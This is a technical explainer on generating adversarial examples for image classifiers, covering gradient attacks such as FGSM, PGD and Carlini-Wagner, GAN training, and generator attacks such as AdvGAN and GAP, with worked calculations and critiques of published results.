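# Using generative adversarial networks to produce adversarial examples

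## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and generative adversarial networks

In a generator attack, the attacker trains a neural network, the generator, to make slight changes to an ordinary input, such as a photograph, so that another neural network, the target classifier, mislabels it. Many generator attacks also train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered inputs from real ones. The attacker trains the generator against the discriminator so that the changes look natural. Together, the two networks form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

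Generators are attractive mostly because they are fast once trained. Older methods run a new optimisation for every image, whereas a generator attack moves that work into training and then needs only one forward pass per adversarial example. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) timed their generator at under 0.01 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 0.06 seconds for the fastest gradient method and more than three hours for a full optimisation. These times exclude training the generator. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) expect a generator to be faster than the fastest gradient method only if it is not much larger than the target network.

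Generators and gradient attacks can also be combined. The generator in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) attacks models that handle both images and text. It can be used alone or to supply the starting point for a gradient attack.

### Budgets, goals and access

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier mislabel it, although a person would still label it correctly. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, the result $x' = x + \delta$ is an untargeted adversarial example for a classifier $f$ when $f(x') \neq y$ and a person would still label $x'$ as $y$.

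A program can't easily check what a person would answer, so researchers working on images tend to limit the size of $\delta$ instead. They assume that any change within this limit, called the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, leaves the true label unchanged. They usually measure size with the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value.

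Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets any number of values change by up to eight levels each, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by eight levels gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller L2 norm, 1.0, but the change is about 32 times the L-infinity budget.

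Neither norm tracks human eyesight closely, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede this about every norm they use. A sensible budget also depends on the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used 0.007 on a photograph and 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They defend the larger budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a recent review and benchmark, allow 16/255 on photographs. An attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal) means little unless the budget and dataset are reported with it.

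The difficulty of an attack also depends on its goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label $t$ that the attacker chose in advance. When Carlini and Wagner attacked an MNIST classifier with their best method, the average L2 change was 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a wrong digit picked at random and 6.03 for the hardest one. Because the choice of target can change the result by a factor of about three, targeted attacks are hard to compare unless papers report how they chose their targets.

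Attacks differ, finally, in what the attacker can see:

- **White-box:** the attacker has the target's weights throughout and can compute gradients through it at any time.
- **Semi-white-box:** the attacker needs the weights only while the generator trains. The term comes from Xiao and colleagues.
- **Black-box:** the attacker never has the weights. Wang and colleagues divide this case by what remains available: the target's numerical scores, its final labels only, or nothing at all. With nothing, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a surrogate model that can be inspected and relies on transfer, the tendency of such examples to work on other models too.

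A semi-white-box attack requires the target model's weights during training, because the generator is trained using the target's gradients. The attacker no longer needs access to the target when the attack runs, so the result is easy to mistake for a black-box one.

### Gradient-based attacks

Ordinary training computes how the loss (a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is) changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower it. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input value. It then moves the input so that the loss goes up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attacks of this family as approximate solutions to a single problem:

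$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights.

**The fast gradient sign method.** This attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and which usually goes by FGSM, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per input value. The method keeps only the sign of each number and moves the corresponding input value by the whole budget in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the best possible move under an L-infinity limit, because the limit applies to each value separately. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label $t$ and subtracts the step instead.

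A logistic regression classifier with a three-pixel input $x$ computes a score $z = w \cdot x + b$ and labels the input positive when $z$ is above zero. In this example, the weights are $w = (3, -4, 2)$, the offset is $b = -0.8$, and the input is $x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60)$, whose correct label is positive.

1. The score is $1.5 - 1.6 + 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.3$. The classifier is right, with a probability of 0.57.
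2. For a positive input the gradient of the loss is $-(1 - 0.574)\,w$, or about $(-1.28, 1.70, -0.85)$. Its signs are $(-1, +1, -1)$.
3. With a budget of 0.05, the new input is $(0.45, 0.45, 0.55)$.
4. The new score is $1.35 - 1.80 + 1.10 - 0.8 = -0.15$. The probability of "positive" falls to 0.46 and the label flips.

The score fell by 0.45, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights ($0.05 \times 9$). With a budget of 8/255, the same step would have left the score slightly positive, at about 0.02.

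The three-pixel example understates the attack's strength, because the effect grows with the number of input values even when the L-infinity size of the change stays the same. If the input had 3,072 values and the average absolute weight were only 0.03, a hundredth of the one above, a step of 8/255 would move the score by about 2.9. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

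Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts.

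**Projected gradient descent.** If the loss surface bends, one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget. The projection $\Pi$ clips any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. In the three-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.02$, each pixel would be 0.02 from its original value after one step and 0.04 after two. The third step would take it to 0.06, and the clip would return it to 0.05. Repeating the step helps against a deep network, because the gradient changes along the way, but not against a linear classifier, where PGD ends exactly where FGSM did.

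Wang and colleagues tested FGSM with perturbations of at most 16/255. The single-step version fooled ResNet-50, the network whose gradients it used, on 49.2% of images, and the ten-step version fooled it on 99.6%. When they passed the same images to a different network, VGG-16, the ten-step attack fooled it less often than the single-step attack (36.5% versus 54.6%). Repeated steps seem to fit the perturbation to one model's peculiarities, so a strong white-box attack can transfer poorly.

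PGD became a standard test because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They restarted it from 100,000 random points within the allowed perturbation around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is evidence only about what gradient methods can find, and they acknowledge that isolated inputs with much higher loss may exist. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes a later test, AutoAttack, as an ensemble of four attacks that need no hand-tuned settings, two of them refinements of PGD. Using several attacks guards against the failure of any one.

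**The Carlini-Wagner attack.** FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$. In its L2 form, their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x + \delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$, the classifier's raw score before the softmax layer converts scores to probabilities. The function $g$ is a margin loss. If the target label scores 2 and the highest-scoring other label scores 5, $g$ is 3, and it shrinks as the gap closes. With $\kappa = 0$, $g$ reaches zero once the two scores are equal and stays there if the target's score rises further, so the search can then focus entirely on making the change smaller. With a larger $\kappa$, the target label must outscore every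 other label by at least $\kappa$ before $g$ stops falling, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

On MNIST with randomly chosen target labels, the margin loss found an adversarial example for every input when computed on raw scores (logits), but for only 44% of inputs when computed on softmax probabilities. The attack writes each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$ and optimises $w_i$, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping. It also repeats the whole search for different values of $c$, looking for the smallest one that still succeeds.

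Optimisation of this kind produces small perturbations but does not guarantee their size. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) points out that it only penalises distance, whereas FGSM enforces a hard limit on the change to each pixel. The natural result to report is therefore the average distance needed, and a fair comparison with an attack that works within a fixed limit has to convert one measure into the other.

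Most of the computation in per-image attacks goes into calculating gradients. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) explains that each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the target, but finds that much of this computation is redundant from one step to the next. FGSM takes one step, and a typical PGD run takes ten or more. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target label, though they add that 1,000 steps usually come close to the best result. *GENADA* (2026), which builds a generator attack on time series, notes that random restarts multiply the computation further.

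Training a generator reduces total computation only if the generator is then used to attack enough images. Suppose, for illustration, that training makes 60 passes over 50,000 images, with one gradient computation through the target for each image in each pass. Ten-step PGD could attack 300,000 images with the same three million gradient computations. Someone who wants to test a classifier once on a thousand images therefore has little reason to train a generator for speed alone.

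### The two networks of a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed the GAN to produce new data, with no classifier under attack. The word "adversarial" refers there to the rivalry between the two networks. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data. One objective covers both:

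$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images and is highest when $D$ gives them probabilities near 1. The second is an average over generated images and is highest when $D$ gives them probabilities near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and the generator's weights to lower it. Since one network's gain is the other's loss, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this a zero-sum game.

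If the discriminator assigns 0.9 to every real image and 0.2 to every generated one, the sum is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8$, about $-0.33$. As the generated images improve, the discriminator separates them from real ones less well and the sum falls. In theory, it reaches its minimum of $-\log 4$, about $-1.39$, when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real data and the best available discriminator assigns 0.5 to every image.

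In practice the two networks take turns training. The discriminator takes one or a few gradient steps on a mixed batch of real and generated images. The generator then takes one step, using gradients that flow back through the discriminator and give the direction in which each generated pixel should change to look more real. Goodfellow and colleagues had to change the generator's objective to make this work early in training. When the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of only 0.01 of being real, $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat with respect to the discriminator's raw score. They had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has a gradient about a hundred times as large at that point.

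The two networks are hard to keep in balance. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes two common failures. One network may get so far ahead that the gradients fade and learning stops, or the generator may settle on a few high-scoring outputs and repeat them, which is called mode collapse.

Adding a third network, the target classifier, turns a GAN into an attack. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and its output provides a second training signal. The generator then usually takes a real image as input, with or without random numbers. An ordinary discriminator scores whether an image looks real, not whether an altered 3 is still a 3, so it can't establish that an image is an adversarial example. With no limit on the change, the generator could meet both training objectives by producing a realistic 7, which the classifier would correctly label "7".

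### The first generator attacks, 2017 to 2018

The GAN idea was first applied to adversarial attacks in malware. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, February 2017) presented MalGAN, a system that disguises malicious programs from a detector whose workings the attacker can't see. It represents each program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program calls a given system function, and it may only add features, since removing one could break the program. MalGAN has two networks, like a GAN, but it replaces the discriminator, so nothing in the system scores whether the result looks like a real program. The replacement is a substitute detector, which learns to copy the hidden detector's verdicts and passes gradients to the generator.

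A month later Baluja and Fischer applied trained attackers to image classifiers, without using a discriminator. Their feed-forward network learned to alter images so that the classifier gave a chosen wrong label, while a distance penalty kept each output close to the original image. They compare this to artistic style transfer, where the first method ran gradient descent on every picture and a later one trained a network to transfer the style in a single pass.

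In January 2018, Xiao and colleagues combined these ideas in AdvGAN, which trains an image generator against both a fixed target classifier and an actual GAN discriminator. They reasoned that a learned measure of realism should give more natural images than a distance penalty alone. For targets with hidden weights, they used a method similar to MalGAN's, in which the attacker keeps retraining a substitute model on the target's outputs for newly generated images.

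## Training a generator against a discriminator and a target classifier

AdvGAN connects three neural networks. The generator $G$ takes an ordinary image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, an array of the same size as the image. The discriminator $D$ and the target classifier $f$ both receive the altered image $x + G(x)$, and each supplies a training signal. The output of $D$ measures how real the altered image looks, and the output of $f$ measures how close the prediction is to the wrong label the attacker wants. Training updates the weights of $G$ and $D$ but not those of $f$.

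Xiao and colleagues adapted the designs of $G$ and $D$ from research on image-to-image translation, in which a network turns one picture into another. One source was *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016), whose networks convert maps to aerial photographs and add colour to black-and-white pictures. AdvGAN's equations include no latent vector, so the trained generator's output depends only on the input image.

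### The training loop

$G$ and $D$ take turns, as in an ordinary GAN. One round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of real images, compute $G(x)$ for each one and add it to the image.
2. Pass the original and the altered images through $D$, and adjust the weights of $D$ so that it separates them better. The weights of $G$ stay as they are.
3. Pass the altered images through $D$ again and also through $f$. Compute three losses: one for failing to fool $f$, one for looking unreal to $D$, and one for too large a perturbation. Adjust only the weights of $G$ to lower their weighted sum.
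4. Move on to the next batch.

Xiao and colleagues used batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They don't report how many rounds they ran or how many discriminator steps they took for each generator step, so anyone rebuilding the attack has to tune both. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), an extension of the method, also alternates between training the two networks.

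When training ends, the attacker keeps $G$ and can discard both $D$ and $f$. However, $G$ produces only one perturbation per image, and an attacker who holds only $G$ can't tell whether it worked. A per-image attack can check the target's output and continue until the label changes.

A second drawback is that the method, taken literally, needs a separate generator for every target label. $G$ receives the image but not the label $t$ that the attacker wants, and the losses contain one fixed $t$. Training one generator per label is manageable for the ten digits of MNIST but much less so for a classifier with a thousand labels.

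### How gradients pass through a frozen classifier

Freezing $f$ means leaving its weights out of the update. Gradients still have to flow through it, because they are the only information $G$ gets about how to fool it. Writing $x' = x + G(x)$ for the altered image and $\theta_G$ for the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial x'} \cdot \frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial \theta_G}$$

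where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the fooling loss. The factor $\partial L_{\text{adv}} / \partial x'$ describes how the loss changes with each pixel, which is the same kind of gradient that FGSM and PGD use. Computing it requires the weights of $f$ but doesn't alter them. The factor $\partial G(x) / \partial \theta_G$ then converts a desired change in the pixels into a change in the generator's weights.

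The three-pixel classifier from the previous section can illustrate this. Its score is $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 2x_3 - 0.8$, and it labels an input positive when the score is above zero. Suppose a simple generator has three weights $v_1, v_2, v_3$, all starting at zero, and adds $v_i x_i$ to pixel $i$. The attacker wants the label "negative", so uses the score as the loss.

1. For the input $(0.50, 0.40, 0.60)$, the score is 0.3 and its gradient with respect to the pixels is $(3, -4, 2)$.
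2. Multiplying each entry by its pixel value gives the gradient for the generator's weights, $(1.5, -1.6, 1.2)$.
3. A step of size 0.1 against this gradient sets the weights to $(-0.15, 0.16, -0.12)$.
4. The generator now outputs the perturbation $(-0.075, 0.064, -0.072)$. The score falls to about $-0.33$ and the label flips.

The update leaves the classifier's weights at 3, $-4$ and 2, but it changes the generator's output even for images that weren't used in the update. For a new input $(0.60, 0.30, 0.50)$, with a score of 0.8, the generator outputs the perturbation $(-0.09, 0.048, -0.06)$, which lowers the score to about 0.22. The label doesn't flip, but this is a large drop for an image on which nobody computed a gradient. Training on many images makes such drops more reliable, provided that the images have enough in common for one set of generator weights to work for all of them.

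Two programming mistakes can spoil this step. If the attacker switches off gradient computation for $f$ altogether, gradients from the fooling loss cannot reach $G$, so $G$ learns nothing about the target. If the attacker leaves $f$ in training mode, any batch normalisation layers keep updating their running averages of their inputs. The classifier then changes during the attack even though its weights stay fixed, and the final success rate may be measured on a slightly different model from the one under test.

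Recent work still uses a frozen target. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) trains an attack generator against a frozen classifier, but uses no discriminator in the attack stage. To keep the outputs realistic, the training penalises their distance from the outputs of a frozen copy of an ordinary generator.

### The fooling loss

AdvGAN's general formula allows any loss that could be used to train $f$, such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues instead averaged the Carlini-Wagner margin $g$ over the batch, with $\kappa = 0$, so that $L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x[g(x')]$. For each image, $g$ is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target label's, or zero if the image already fools $f$. Only images that don't yet fool $f$ therefore contribute to this term's gradient.

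Cross-entropy is harder than the margin loss to combine with other losses using fixed weights, because its gradient changes so much during an attack. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient at about a millionth near an ordinary image and about a half near the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large by the end, when the search should be keeping the change small. In their per-image attacks on MNIST with randomly chosen target labels, cross-entropy needed an average L2 change of 4.35, about a quarter more than the margin loss. AdvGAN also keeps its weights constant, so the same argument probably applies, although Xiao and colleagues don't test it.

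Reimplementing the attack from the formula in Xiao and colleagues' paper can make it fail, because they print a plus sign before the required lead $\kappa$ where Carlini and Wagner have a minus sign. The sign makes no difference at $\kappa = 0$, but at $\kappa = 5$ the printed version would become constant while the target label still trailed by five, so the attack would stop raising the target label's relative score before it had succeeded.

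### The GAN loss

Xiao and colleagues first write the GAN loss in the logarithmic form of an ordinary GAN, with $x + G(x)$ in the place of an image made from random numbers. For the experiments they switched to a least-squares version from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. $D$ and $G$ then each minimise a loss of their own:

$$L_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_x[(D(x) - 1)^2] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_x[D(x')^2], \qquad L_{\text{GAN}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_x[(D(x') - 1)^2]$$

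The discriminator learns to output 1 for real images and 0 for altered ones, and the generator learns to move the discriminator's output for altered images towards 1. This output is no longer a probability and can go above 1 or below 0.

Mao and colleagues replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared one because the logarithmic loss has almost no gradient for generated images that are well on the "real" side of the discriminator's boundary, even if they are far from any real data. For example, if a generated image has a raw score of 3, which converts to a probability of 0.95, the generator's logarithmic loss is only about 0.05 and its gradient is about as small. The squared loss is 2, and its gradient moves the score back towards 1. On five collections of scene photographs, Mao and colleagues found that the squared loss gave better pictures and steadier training. Xiao and colleagues cite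 those advantages but don't compare the two losses in an attack.

If the altered images followed exactly the same distribution as the originals, the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere, as in an ordinary GAN, and the generator's squared loss would settle at 0.125. A loss that levels off near this value can be a sign that the generator and discriminator are balanced, or that the discriminator is too weak to find the differences.

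The real images used to train $D$ also affect what it learns. Xiao and colleagues take them from the original class of $x$, so that an altered 3 has to resemble real 3s. However, their formula gives $D$ an image without its label, so the class restriction only helps if the attacker trains a separate discriminator for each class or supplies the label as an extra input. Otherwise, preserving the digit's identity depends mostly on the size limit.

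### The size limit and the combined loss

The remaining loss penalises perturbations whose L2 norm exceeds a bound $c$ set by the attacker:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\right]$$

This is called a hinge loss, and it is zero up to the bound and then rises linearly. Shrinking a perturbation that is already within the bound does not lower this loss, so the generator can use perturbations as large as the bound. Xiao and colleagues add that the hinge loss can also stabilise GAN training.

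The full loss is the weighted sum

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of realism and size relative to fooling the classifier. The hinge is a price, not a prohibition. With $\beta = 10$, each extra unit of norm above the bound costs 10. If a further unit would cut the fooling loss by 12, the generator does better by exceeding the bound, and nothing in the formula prevents it.

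The hinge loss also penalizes the perturbation's L2 norm, while the published tests all limit its L-infinity norm. In a 784-pixel MNIST image, an L2 norm of 2.0 could come from changing every pixel by about 0.07 or from changing four pixels from black to white. The second perturbation far exceeds a limit of 0.3 per pixel. Xiao and colleagues state that all their adversarial examples obey the L-infinity limits, but they don't explain how they enforced them or give their values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $c$.

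### A worked loss computation

The numbers below are illustrative and describe a single image, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and a bound of $c = 2.0$. At the start, $f$ assigns a logit of 2.0 to the target label and 3.5 to the highest-scoring other label. The perturbation has a norm of 2.4, and $D$ outputs 0.3.

- The fooling loss is $3.5 - 2.0 = 1.5$.
- The GAN loss is $\frac{1}{2}(0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.245$. Some programs leave out the factor of one half, which would make it 0.49.
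- The hinge loss is $2.4 - 2.0 = 0.4$, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 4.0.

The total is 5.745. Suppose an update to $G$ then raises the target label's score above those of the other labels and slightly shrinks the perturbation. Suppose further updates bring the perturbation within the bound.

| | At the start | After an update that fools $f$ | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
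| Best rival logit | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Norm of $G(x)$ | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Output of $D$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Fooling loss | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GAN loss, times $\alpha$ | 0.245 | 0.18 | 0.125 |
| Hinge loss, times $\beta$ | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.745 | 1.18 | 0.125 |

After the update, the fooling loss is zero and no longer contributes a gradient to $G$. The hinge loss still does, because the norm is 0.1 above the bound, and so does the discriminator. In the last column, only the discriminator can contribute a gradient, and only if its output would change when the pixels change. If $D$ outputs 0.5 for every image, its gradient is zero and the generator can't learn anything more from it.

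The generator's update depends on the slope of each loss, not its size. Between the first two columns, the hinge loss falls from 4.0 to 1.0, but its slope stays the same, since reducing the norm by 0.1 lowers the loss by 1.0 in both cases. The slope of the GAN loss with respect to the output of $D$ changes only from $-0.7$ to $-0.6$. Only the slope of the fooling loss falls to zero. These slopes are taken with respect to different quantities, so they don't show by themselves which term dominates. That also depends on how strongly each pixel affects the logits, the norm and the output of $D$.

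If the attacker had used cross-entropy, the fooling loss would not have dropped to zero. With logits of 3.4 and 3.1 and all others much lower, cross-entropy is still about 0.55, and it keeps falling as the lead grows. With the margin loss and $\kappa = 0$, the loss is zero from a tie onward, so it does not push the generator any further. If the discriminator then pushes the image back across the boundary, the fooling loss becomes positive and pushes it out again, so adversarial examples tend to end up only just on the wrong side. Such examples may be fragile. Carlini and Wagner point out that image files store whole numbers and that rounding to them can undo an attack that makes very small changes, so they count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

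### Results on undefended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN in 2018 on three MNIST classifiers, which they call A, B and C, and on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. None of the five had any defence. The attack was semi-white-box, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The published conference paper gives these rates:

| Target classifier | Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
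|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Model B | MNIST | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 99.3% |

The results show that a single trained network can fool a classifier on nearly every image. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because a generator has to find a rule that works across a whole dataset, while a per-image attack handles one image at a time. Xiao and colleagues also found that the success rate on MNIST dropped when they removed the discriminator's loss. The more accurate of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers was easier to fool, so higher accuracy on ordinary images didn't mean greater resistance to attack here, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

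The rates are much weaker evidence that AdvGAN is a strong attack, because the task was fairly easy. Two years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had reached 100% on undefended classifiers for both datasets with per-image attacks. With randomly chosen target labels, their L-infinity attack needed an average change of 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, about half of what AdvGAN was allowed. The comparison is closest for model C, which has the same architecture as Carlini and Wagner's MNIST classifier, although each group trained its own copy. Some images may have needed a larger change than AdvGAN's limits allowed, but the limits were clearly generous.

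It's also unclear exactly what the percentages measure. The paper's method and examples concern targeted attacks, but Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the target labels for these rates or how many images they attacked. Some target digits are much harder to reach than others, so a different mix of targets could change AdvGAN's rates, perhaps by more than the differences between models A, B and C.

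### Larger photographs and the human study

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so Xiao and colleagues also tested photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. They took 100 images from the development set of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The set was compatible with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the target was Inception-v3, a widely used classifier. For each image, they chose a wrong label at random and tried to make the classifier predict it. All 100 attacks succeeded without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

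A perfect score on 100 images is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 97%, at the 95% confidence level. A bigger uncertainty is whether the generator had been trained on those images, since Xiao and colleagues don't say which images they used to train it for this test. If they included the 100 test photographs, the result would show that the generator could fit those images, but not that it could attack new ones, which is the main reason for having a generator. They also don't explain how a generator that receives no target label handled a different random label for each image.

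The researchers then showed the same 100 pairs of original and adversarial images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw each pair for two seconds and then had unlimited time to choose the image that looked more realistic. Each worker could do at most 20 of these tasks. The researchers collected 500 choices from 50 workers, about five for each pair. Workers chose the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

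The paper reports this as 49.4% ± 1.96% without defining the range. If all 500 choices were independent, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 54%. The real interval is probably somewhat wider, because groups of choices came from the same worker or concerned the same pair. The result therefore rules out a strong preference for the original photographs but not a slight one.

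The study also doesn't show that the discriminator was responsible for the result. A change of 0.01 per pixel is hard to see whatever method produces it. Without a discriminator, Carlini and Wagner could make the same classifier give an image any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which is a single brightness level. The study would have needed a second set of images from an attack without a discriminator, at the same budget and preferably a larger one, to show that adversarial training against $D$ makes images look more natural. It would also have needed some visibly damaged images to confirm that workers could spot a difference in two seconds and weren't guessing.

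Xiao and colleagues did not run a human study on MNIST, where a budget of 0.3 makes changes plainly visible. They rely on examples printed in the paper, and describe the original digit as "somewhat highlighted" by the perturbations in their black-box attacks. The workers in the human study judged realism without naming what they saw, so the study gives only indirect evidence that people would still assign the original label. That is safe to assume for a change of 0.01, but with a larger budget, a tester would have to ask people for the label.

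## Choosing the output, the size limit and whether to keep the discriminator

AdvGAN outputs a separate perturbation for each image, limits its size with a penalty, targets one label and trains a discriminator. None of these features is essential to a generator attack, because researchers have built working attacks that differ on each one, including several with no discriminator.

### A whole image or an added perturbation

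A generator can output a finished adversarial example or only the change to add to the original. Baluja and Fischer describe both designs. Their perturbation network computes

$$x' = \tanh(x + \mathcal{G}(x))$$

where tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. If the weights of $\mathcal{G}$ start small, the output starts fairly close to the original, and training only has to find a useful change. Taken literally, though, the formula also reduces contrast, because tanh turns a value of 1 into 0.76 even when the network adds nothing. With a tight budget it is safer to add the perturbation directly and clip the result.

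Their other design rebuilds the whole image, as an autoencoder does, but the fooling loss keeps the copy from being exact. They used it for their MNIST experiments. The network has to learn to copy images as well as to fool the classifier, and every copying error counts toward the size limit. Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, add that such networks lose fine detail, which may make their outputs easier to detect. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, considered both designs and chose to output the perturbation because this gave them better control over its size. Their method is usually called GAP.

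*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) returns to generating whole images but changes the generator's input to a list of random numbers and the features that the target's last convolutional layer computes for the original image. These features already summarise the image, so the generator doesn't need layers to compress it. Unlike with AdvGAN, though, the attacker needs most of the target's layers every time the attack runs.

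Mangla and colleagues report success rates of 98.4% on MNIST and of 97.2% and 99.92% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, all slightly above the AdvGAN rates they list for comparison. These results are weak evidence for the design because the loss is untargeted, which makes the task easier than the targeted attacks that AdvGAN's paper concentrates on, and because they give no limit on perturbation size for the rates.

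A generator can even work without an original image. Yu, Song and Lu (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, trained one that turns random numbers and a class label into an invented image $x'$ and a perturbation $r$, and then blends the two:

$$x_f = \frac{x' + p\,r}{1 + p}$$

With their setting of $p = 0.25$, the result is 80% image and 20% perturbation. Because the formula is a weighted average, every pixel stays within the valid range if $x'$ and $r$ are both inside it. They tested the method only on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

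### One perturbation per image or one for all images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most of the images it is added to. To produce one, the builder gives the generator noise instead of an image. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) uses a vector of 100 random numbers, and Poursaeed and colleagues use a fixed random pattern the same size as the image. In each round of training, the generator outputs one perturbation. The program adds it to a batch of images and updates the generator using the gradient of the frozen target's loss on those images.

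GAP's untargeted loss is $-\log H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the target's output and the correct label. The logarithm matters when one perturbation has to work on many images, because the loss falls only slightly when the classifier becomes even more wrong about an image it already mislabels badly. Raising $H$ from 1 to 2 on one image lowers the loss by 0.69, but raising it from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 0.10.

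After training, the attacker can save the pattern and discard the generator, since attacking a new image only requires adding the pattern to it. Keeping the generator lets the attacker produce many different patterns. Hayes and Danezis found that this variety did not weaken the attack. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the error rate was 66.6% when they varied the noise during training and 66.1% when they kept it fixed.

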